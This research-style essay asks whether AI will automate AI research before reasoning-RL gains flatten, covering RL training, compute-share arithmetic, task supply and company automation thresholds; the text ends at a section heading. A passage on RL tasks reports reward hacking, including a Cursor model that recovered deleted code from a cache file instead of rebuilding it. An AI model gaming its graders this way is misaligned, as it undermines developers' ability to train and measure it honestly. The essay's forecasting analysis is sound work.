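# Will AI automate AI research before the gains from reasoning reinforcement learning flatten?

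## The two dates and why their order might matter

Companies use large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since late 2024, much of the models' improvement has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, more loosely called reasoning RL. In this method, a model works through problems whose answers a computer can check, and training rewards it for getting them right. Nobody knows how long the method can keep producing gains at its early pace. AI systems have also taken on more of the work of AI research since late 2024, and at some point they may do most or all of it.

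If AI systems take over AI research while reasoning RL is still producing gains, progress could speed up sharply. If the gains slow down first, people may get more time to study these systems and make them safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, some experts expect current training techniques to plateau, while others think using AI for AI research could create a feedback loop that accelerates progress.

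### How a current model is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next piece of text better. They track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts and code but only continues whatever text it receives.

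Post-training is everything developers then do to the base model. An older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Collecting human judgments is slow, and people are bad at judging whether a ten-page calculation is right. Reasoning RL replaces the human judge with an automatic check, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the main improvement over the older form.

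The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually open account of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model received 32 questions from subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, and wrote 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. Every attempt consisted of reasoning followed by a final answer. A program then marked the answers without assessing the quality of the reasoning. It compared mathematics answers with the known solutions and ran the model's code against a set of tests. A further reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

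What counts in the update is how an attempt did compared with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, its score (the "advantage") was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Leave the formatting reward aside and suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make text like that of the high-scoring attempts more probable and text like that of the others less so. Two safeguards keep any one step from moving the model too far: a cap on the size of the change, and a penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the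 model.

If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all 16 are wrong, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to get the answer, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time.

During training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer, although nobody had instructed it to write more. It checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches. The same loop can train an agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent takes a series of actions instead of writing one long answer, and is rewarded at the end, for instance when software passes its tests.

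The third place to spend computing power (or "compute") is inference, the running of a trained model. A reasoning model can use more inference compute on a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text in which it works toward an answer. The American company OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its first such model, o1, performed better both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The two depend on each other. According to a primer on reasoning models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the original GPT-4 gained little from simple instructions to think for longer. Reinforcement learning made the extra text worth generating. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model.

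### Why reasoning RL could grow so fast at first

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the standard explanation for the early gains in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that companies had mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning on chains of thought became a new focus in 2024. Every company was still spending little on the new stage, he wrote, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains".

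A low starting point matters because early increases in reasoning RL add little to a company's total compute. In an invented example, a company uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reasoning RL. Raising RL tenfold increases the total from 101 to 110, or about 9 percent. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, to 200. The one after that raises it more than fivefold, to 1,100, which requires new data centres and probably years of waiting, even though the method works as well as before.

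The RL runway is the time left in which reasoning RL can add capability faster than growth in total training compute alone would allow. Its length depends on how large a share of training compute RL already used at a given date, which companies seldom publish.

### Three meanings of flattening

The claim that the gains from reasoning RL will flatten can mean any of three things, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides mean different things.

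The invented numbers describe compute convergence. Once RL makes up a large part of all training compute, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total, and Epoch AI has tried to estimate when that happens. This would end the unusual period in which RL compute grew much faster than everything else. Models would keep improving, perhaps quickly, because better data and algorithms may have driven most of the progress so far, as Epoch AI acknowledges in the same analysis.

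Whether returns are diminishing depends on how much each further tenfold increase in spending improves a model. Amodei's essay gives a made-up example of normal scaling in which a $1 million model solves 20 percent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each step adds the same amount but costs ten times as much as the last. So even a steady trend eventually becomes too expensive to continue, and a trend that bends downward does so sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that reasoning RL scales poorly and that its very low starting point hid this for a while. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on RL scaling.

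A task shortage would leave companies with spare chips and too few problems to train models on. The supply of suitable problems is limited, and Epoch AI notes that it may be hard to find, write or generate enough varied ones. A question that a model always answers correctly is no longer useful for training it, so better models need harder questions, with answers that are still easy to check. Mathematics fits this well because a computer can verify a formal proof, but much valuable work is harder to judge. The Epoch AI primer gives the example of video editing, where it takes an experienced person to tell whether one cut is better than another, and the feedback is expensive and infrequent.

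These three limits can arrive years apart, and in any order. A company could run short of good tasks while RL is still a small part of its budget. Or RL compute could catch up with total compute while tasks are still plentiful and each tenfold increase in RL compute improves results as much as before. The limits also interact, since a company that sees poor returns will probably stop raising RL's share well before it has to. To outsiders, all three would look like slower improvement on tests, but they have different remedies. AI systems that are good at research could plausibly write new tasks and find more efficient training methods, but they would have a much harder time producing more chips.

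### Comparing two uncertain dates

The question is whether AI will automate AI research before or after reasoning RL flattens. Both dates depend on definitions. Automation ranges from an AI that writes most of the code to one that could replace the whole research staff, and flattening has the three meanings above. The question is only well defined once someone chooses a degree of automation and a meaning of flattening. Even then, the answer will be a probability, P(*A* < *F*), where *A* is the automation date and *F* is the flattening date.

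*A* and *F* are connected, so it would be a mistake to estimate them separately and compare the midpoints. Reasoning RL works best on tasks that can be checked automatically, including programming, which makes up a large part of AI research. If RL keeps working for a long time, *F* is late and *A* is probably early. If it stalls soon, the reverse holds. This makes a wide gap between the dates more likely, whichever comes first. Heavier spending makes both dates earlier, because it speeds up progress toward automation but also uses up the remaining room to scale RL faster. It therefore often helps to measure that room in tenfold increases of RL compute rather than in months, and to ask whether the remaining increases are enough to reach automation.

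The reason to care about the order comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated this as a chain of premises that holds only if no disaster, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones.

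Good does not mention any particular training method in his argument. A machine capable enough to start the process could come from reasoning RL or from something else. The remaining gains from reasoning RL may determine whether current methods get that far before their progress slows.

If automation comes first, AI systems will be doing the research while reasoning RL is still producing gains, and a company can put many copies of them to work on its successor. Limits that look firm to a few thousand human researchers might not hold for long. Salvaggio (2026) makes a serious objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*: code is easy to verify, and models that get better at verifiable tasks need not get better at the other things that improving themselves would require. Those probably include choosing a research question and recognising that an approach has failed. If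 the objection is right, an AI could automate most of the programming and the company would still have to wait for its human researchers.

If the gains flatten first, companies will have AI systems that are useful in research but cannot run it. Progress could still come from pretraining, growth in total compute, and human researchers using strong tools. Those tools might be good enough to bring full automation only months later than it would otherwise have come, but if they aren't, the delay could last many years.

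Automation and flattening could also come at about the same time. This could fairly naturally happen if the last cheap tenfold increases in RL training produce the first AI systems that can do research on their own. Automation would then speed up progress while the flattening slowed it down. Test results might show steady improvement, and someone watching them might not notice that the source of progress had changed completely.

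The order of the two dates may also matter less if another source of gains replaces reasoning RL. Amodei's essay says that what companies scale changes every so often, as it did when reasoning RL joined pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise allows that researchers may discover approaches that get around current bottlenecks. The next source could be a better way of pretraining, models that keep learning from use, or training that teaches many AI systems to work together. People could find it without automated researchers, as they did reasoning RL. Reasoning RL could then flatten on schedule, and we would learn little from that date about when AI research will be automated, just as a 2023 forecast about pretraining alone would have missed most of what came next.

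## Degrees of automation in AI research

AI will probably automate AI research in stages rather than on a single date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the work of building a model into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. An AI might be better than any human at building code and datasets and still contribute almost nothing to deciding what to work on.

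### From coding help to full automation

With coding assistance, a person directs the work and AI writes some or most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees first copied short snippets out of chatbots, then used agents that edited whole files, and now hand over hours of work at a time. By May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers still set the goals and review the results, so a company can have AI write nearly all its code and remain at this stage.

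The next threshold is the automated coder (AC), which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company past this point might still keep its engineers, because having both is better than having AI alone. The share of code that AI writes doesn't determine whether a company has reached the threshold. If AI writes 95 percent of the lines but only engineers can fix the worst faults, the company might still choose to keep the engineers rather than the AI.

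Automating experiments means AI takes an idea from a person, writes the code to test it, runs the test, fixes whatever breaks and reports the result. Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of this. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a real-world gain, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and reasoning RL trains models well on that kind of work.

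Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is harder to score. It includes choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested a small part of it, choosing the next step in a work session, which is a much smaller decision than choosing what to spend a year on. It picked 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had chosen poorly and taken a detour. Models were given the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, then compared the proposal with the human's choice. The best model won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

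A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) combines all these abilities. Roughly, an AI is a SAR if a company would rather use it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that could handle the whole development cycle independently, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new AI systems. ASARA is close to SAR, but the two could arrive at different times because ASARA requires AI to cover every step, whereas SAR requires it to outperform the best people. Eth and Davidson argue that a company with ASARA could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. A large enough population of merely competent AI researchers might therefore run the whole cycle before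 any AI had the judgement of the best humans.

### The thresholds companies have set

Anthropic defines its main threshold by the effect on progress. In March 2025 it split an earlier threshold for AI research into the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, defines the second more precisely. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. AI's contribution to the research, rather than extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

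AI could double the pace of Anthropic's research without eliminating anyone's job. People could still make every important decision while AI sped up the rest of the work. Even if AI did all the coding, though, the pace might not double, because a shortage of chips could delay experiments.

OpenAI describes degrees of automation by job title and gives a date for each. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

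On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that a person assigns and directs, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on September 29 (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The company says it is making strong progress toward the March 2028 goal. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision, so it could meet even this goal without reaching ASARA.

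OpenAI's intern needs a good deal of help, according to the company's own numbers. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI reported in a November update that its agents now finished 46 percent of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

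The system is said to handle tasks of several days, yet it finishes fewer than half of much shorter ones by itself. Both can be true because OpenAI's definition of an intern sets no success rate and allows human direction throughout. The announcement is good evidence that agents can do such work some of the time with human direction, but much weaker evidence that they could replace a junior researcher. If OpenAI defines the 2028 researcher just as loosely, that date will also be hard to interpret.

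### Research speedup and progress speedup

A research speedup is how many times faster research work gets done with AI help than without it. A progress speedup is how many times faster models improve as a result. People often quote research speedups as if they were progress speedups, though research speedups are usually much larger.

Even the research speedup is smaller than the speedup on individual tasks. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole job speeds up by

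$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them go 10 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 5 times.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share goes 10 times faster | Upper limit, however fast that share goes |
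|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | none |

The last few percent of the work therefore matter far more than their size suggests. Anthropic already has this problem. Its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude can write it, and they produce more ideas than the company can pursue.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work, but people do more of whatever has become easier. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied this to Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If other work takes up half of an engineer's time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. So either the bottleneck at Anthropic is less strict, or much of the extra code adds little. Anthropic accepts that the 8-fold figure almost certainly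 overstates the gain in productivity.

Counting agents' working hours has a similar weakness. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures effort, although Kahn described it as three days of research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total.

Cotra works through the two further steps needed to get from a research speedup to a progress speedup. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses that compute, so the growth rates of the two add. If each contributes one unit of growth per year, the total is two. To double the total to four while compute keeps adding one, software has to contribute three, so software progress must triple. If software contributed two units to compute's one at the start, it would have to progress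 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range for this step is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speedup is and how much of it AI caused.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour if experiment compute stays the same. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires labour to go 4 to 9 times faster. The easiest improvements also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra roughly guesses that keeping overall progress doubled would require a research speedup of about 10 times.

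If AI makes researchers 4 times faster, software progress doubles. If software and compute contribute equally to model improvement, models then improve only 1.5 times as fast. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, for which Cotra offers no measurement. If experiment compute matters more than labour, models would not improve twice as fast even if researchers became 10 times faster.

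### Which thresholds matter for reasoning RL

For any fixed meaning of flattening, a more demanding threshold can only make it less likely that automation comes first. An AI that runs the whole development cycle must also be able to write the code, so full automation cannot arrive before automated coding does. If *F* is the date of flattening,

$$P(A_{\text{coding}} < F) \ge P(A_{\text{full}} < F)$$

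The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that AI progress will slow down again in 2026 or 2027, when RL will account for a large part of what companies spend on compute. If this flattening happens in 2027, OpenAI's target date for a research intern falls before it and the target date for a full researcher falls after it. People who agree on all these dates could still disagree about whether automation comes first, because they may have different degrees of automation in mind.

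Counting coding assistance as automating AI research would make the question uninformative. Such assistance spread through AI companies within months of the first reasoning models, and nobody disputes that RL was still producing gains then.

The automated coder is more useful for the comparison because reasoning RL directly improves programming. If RL keeps working for a few more years, it will probably produce an automated coder. April 2026 forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland put its arrival in 2028 and 2030. However, Amdahl's law limits how much an automated coder could speed up research as long as people still choose and interpret the experiments.

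For automation to make the flattening of RL unimportant, AI systems have to find another source of gains to replace it, and that takes judgement about what to try. If Salvaggio is right that gains on checkable tasks need not carry over to other abilities, reasoning RL helps least with reaching SAR and ASARA, the thresholds that matter most here.

Anthropic disputes that judgement is so important. It argues that new paradigms arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. On this view, automating experiments would be nearly as valuable as automating all of AI research, even if people still set the direction. That seems plausible for improving an existing method, but less convincing if the gains from reasoning RL flatten and further progress requires a new paradigm.

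Anthropic's doubling threshold is different because it is defined as a rate of progress, so it can be compared directly with a loss of RL gains. Suppose, for illustration, that reasoning RL supplies half of each year's improvement and everything else supplies the other half. Losing the RL gains would halve the pace of progress, but if AI had meanwhile doubled the rest, the pace would stay the same. In that case, the sizes of the two effects would matter more than which came first.

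### Thresholds that pass unnoticed

A serious objection to these thresholds is that nobody may be able to tell when AI crosses some of them. The AC definition, for example, depends on a choice that no company will ever have to make. Layoffs would not prove that AI had met the definition, since companies also lay people off to save money, and continued hiring would not prove that it hadn't.

Anthropic's threshold is numerical but still hard to measure, because the company has to compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI. In a public report in August 2026, it put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.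 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR later examined Anthropic's internal data, but this did not settle the question. It estimated the pace of progress at roughly double, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values well below and well above the threshold, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the withheld evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That same week, Anthropic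 was describing the crossing as possibly imminent.

Tests of the models themselves may not help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

A threshold can be real even if people recognise it late, just as a recession is real even though economists usually date its start months afterwards. The delay matters more for a company that has promised to act when it crosses a threshold, which is a good reason for Anthropic's policy to count expected speedups as well as observed ones. A flattening of the gains from reasoning reinforcement learning is also easiest to see in hindsight, because one disappointing model could be bad luck. If the flattening and the automation threshold come within a few months of each other, people may still disagree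 long afterwards about which came first.

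## How long RL compute can outgrow total training compute

Compute convergence is the easiest kind of flattening to forecast, because its date depends on RL's current share of training compute, how fast RL compute is growing and how fast total training compute is growing. Josh You of Epoch AI tried to estimate all three in May 2025.

The estimate of how fast RL compute grows is based on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which came out four months after o1. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart that put the model's training compute at ten times o1's, but it did not explain what the chart counted. Josh You concluded that it almost certainly counted RL alone, because the chart included an early version of o1 that had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25 percent on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A model with so little total compute could hardly have done that.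 The total training compute of the most advanced models was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, You reasoned, it would catch up with the total perhaps within a year and would then have to slow to the same rate.

### The catch-up calculation

Suppose RL uses 1 percent of training compute and grows tenfold every four months. A year has room for three such steps, so RL grows 1,000-fold while the total grows fourfold, and RL's share multiplies by 250. If *s* is the starting share and *g* stands for growth per year, the time to catch up is

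$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(g_{\text{RL}}/g_{\text{total}})} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 250} \approx 0.83 \text{ years}$$

or ten months. After that, RL can grow only fourfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four.

| RL's starting share | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 8 months | Tenfold every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 months | 3.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 1% | 10 months | 2.2 years | 5 years |
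| 10% | 5 months | 13 months | 2.5 years |

If RL compute grows at the fastest pace, even a large error in its starting share of training compute moves the date by only a few months. An error in RL's growth rate can move the date by years, and Josh You had to infer that rate from a single step between two models from one company.

The calculation also lets RL take all of the compute, although a model needs pretraining before RL can improve it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the best share for RL rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. If RL started at 1 percent and had a ceiling of 28 percent, it would reach that ceiling in about seven months. The ceiling is not firm, because results changed little when the split between pretraining and RL was somewhat off, and the best share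 was still rising at the largest size tested, which is tiny by current standards.

### Where RL started

OpenAI has not published o1's RL compute, so Josh You looked at open models with similar test scores. The best match was DeepSeek's R1. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put its RL at about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of compute), or 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The figure was under 1 percent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two models were first trained on reasoning written by other models, so they are a poor guide to how much RL compute the first reasoning models needed. Josh You judged that o1, and most likely o3, had used less RL compute than the largest training runs used in total, but probably not by many factors of ten.

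R1's share is lower by DeepSeek's own figures. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training took about 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same number for R1, and that preparing data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or between 5 and 6 percent of the 2.66 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pretraining the base model. If o1 also started at 5 percent rather than 20, convergence would come about three months later.

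### What companies have disclosed since

In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as small compared with pretraining. A month later, Elon Musk's xAI announced that it had run RL for its new model "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the run used more than ten times as much compute as any of the company's earlier RL training. If "pretraining scale" means that RL used as much compute as pretraining, xAI's RL compute had caught up two months after You's forecast. It could also mean that RL ran on as many chips as pretraining but for less time. Epoch AI, which estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in total, warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

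*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, gives a more precise figure that is much further from parity, putting the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. That is perhaps double R1's share from almost a year earlier, which is much slower growth than tenfold every four months. DeepSeek says too little spending on post-training is one reason open models trail the leading closed ones, so the share for those closed models is probably higher.

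The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models on top of other developers' base models. For Composer 1.5, in February 2026, Cursor scaled RL up 20-fold and spent more compute on post-training than was used to pretrain the base model, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied. For Composer 2.5, in May, a launch graphic attributed about 85 percent of all compute to Cursor's own further training and RL, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. Some of that was additional pretraining, so RL's share is lower. Still, a company at 85 percent has almost nothing left to gain by shifting compute away from the base model's pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* accordingly describes a next model trained from scratch with ten times the total compute, on a much larger cluster.

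Smaller developers remain far below this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), from October, lists 763 of about 53,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 percent, for the final RL run. The total excludes failed runs and tests. Training on worked examples, which may count as reasoning training depending on the definition, took more than 20 times as long as RL.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in money, chip-hours or FLOP. Chips do less arithmetic per hour during RL because the model spends most of its time generating text one token at a time. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took 4,000 of about 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6 percent, but its FLOP figures give only 0.6 percent. A company can therefore spend as much money on RL as on pretraining while RL still uses fewer FLOP. Spending becomes equal before FLOP does, and it matters more because companies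 are limited by their budgets.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable shares for their latest models, but there is indirect evidence about OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in SemiAnalysis that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most models before September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI judged that by September 2025 post-training compute had grown so much that it could not keep growing at that pace for "much more than a year".

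These disclosures are scattered, but arithmetic shows that the early growth rate of RL compute must have ended, unless total training compute has grown far faster than anyone expected. At that rate, RL compute would have grown tenfold five times between o3's release in April 2025 and December 2026, a factor of 100,000. Even if o3's RL had used only 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about as much as Llama-Nemotron's, RL compute would have reached 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Josh You estimated that the largest complete training runs of May 2025 used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would have taken a run of that size to about 10<sup>27</sup>, a tenth of what RL alone would have needed.

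You's forecast has held up well in its main claim, that RL compute could keep growing as fast as it did from o1 to o3 for only about another year. Its exact date remains unconfirmed for the most important companies. If flattening means the end of this fast growth, it has probably already happened, before the automated coder that Kokotajlo expected in 2028 and Lifland in 2030.

### Experiments and tasks as earlier limits

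RL can stop growing before it has used up the available chips, because companies may have to run many experiments in parallel to learn which problems and rewards work. These experiments could use far more compute than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models used about 10 percent of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. These estimates cover every kind of training and have wide margins of error.

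If experiments have to grow along with the final run, a tenfold larger RL run needs almost ten times the whole research budget. Otherwise, a company can move chips from experiments to training. But final training runs already use 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute, so this could increase training compute at most tenfold, and the full increase would mean stopping all other research.

Experiments and data may have been the limit for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less total compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because RL gave better returns and OpenAI scaled it as far as it could in the time available. Scaling RL further would have required more experiments or training data than OpenAI had.

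RL's data consist of tasks and environments. A task is an instruction with a grader that scores the result, and an environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a working copy of a travel website. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and startups that build environments for them. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which is still small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

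Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, a length they forecast for the following year. At $15 per million tokens, each task uses $480 of compute in one training run, or $2,400 over five. Their company sells environments, so they have an interest in concluding that customers should pay more per task. As a rough guide, though, a $1 billion RL budget would need about 400,000 such tasks, nearly five times the 85,000 prompts that DeepSeek generated for V3.2. A budget ten times larger would need four million, or tasks long enough to use ten times as much compute each.

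It is easier to buy that many tasks than to buy that many good ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control at scale as the main bottleneck. Several wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, since a task it never solves may be impossible. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70 percent of its attempts. The grader also has to withstand reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the work, for instance by looking up the solution in a later version of the code.

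Cursor ran into both problems with Composer 2.5. During training, the model began to solve most of its tasks, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from working software, and the model in training has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. In one case, the model recovered a deleted part of the code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

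*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that automatic generation is becoming the usual way to supply tasks, because people cannot write them by hand as fast as RL uses them up. This makes tasks unlikely to run out suddenly in programming, where software can supply both the problem and the test. Where grading takes an expert's judgement, the supply of tasks still grows only as fast as companies can find and supervise experts.

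### Why slower compute growth need not slow capabilities

Better methods can get more out of the same chips, which raw compute figures don't capture. xAI reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training for Grok 4 six times as compute-efficient. If a company could repeat that gain every year while its compute grew fourfold, its effective RL compute would grow 24-fold a year, or tenfold about every nine months. That is much slower than tenfold every four months but more than twice as fast as chips alone would allow. Matching the original pace would take a 250-fold efficiency gain every year, and no company has reported anything close to that.

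Better tasks can have a similar effect. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that RL had probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks. Companies that have reached convergence have a strong reason to economise on RL compute, whereas OpenAI had little reason to when RL was a small part of its training costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that better environments will push progress above its trend, because it thinks similar advances have sustained the trend so far. If so, better environments could make up for some of the lost compute growth without producing a new jump in progress.

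Returns could also worsen while compute keeps growing, as Ord expects, and a count of FLOP would not reveal that. The best available check is how fast capabilities improve. In October 2026, when RL should have been at or near convergence on You's forecast, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at roughly double its earlier pace. Anthropic does not publish RL's share of its compute, so this cannot prove that a company can pass convergence without slowing down, but it is a good reason not to assume that progress will slow at convergence.

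## What scaling experiments show about RL returns

Companies rarely publish how much each tenfold increase in RL compute improves their models, so most of the public evidence comes from experiments on smaller models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large systematic study. It was carried out mostly at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

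### A curve with a ceiling

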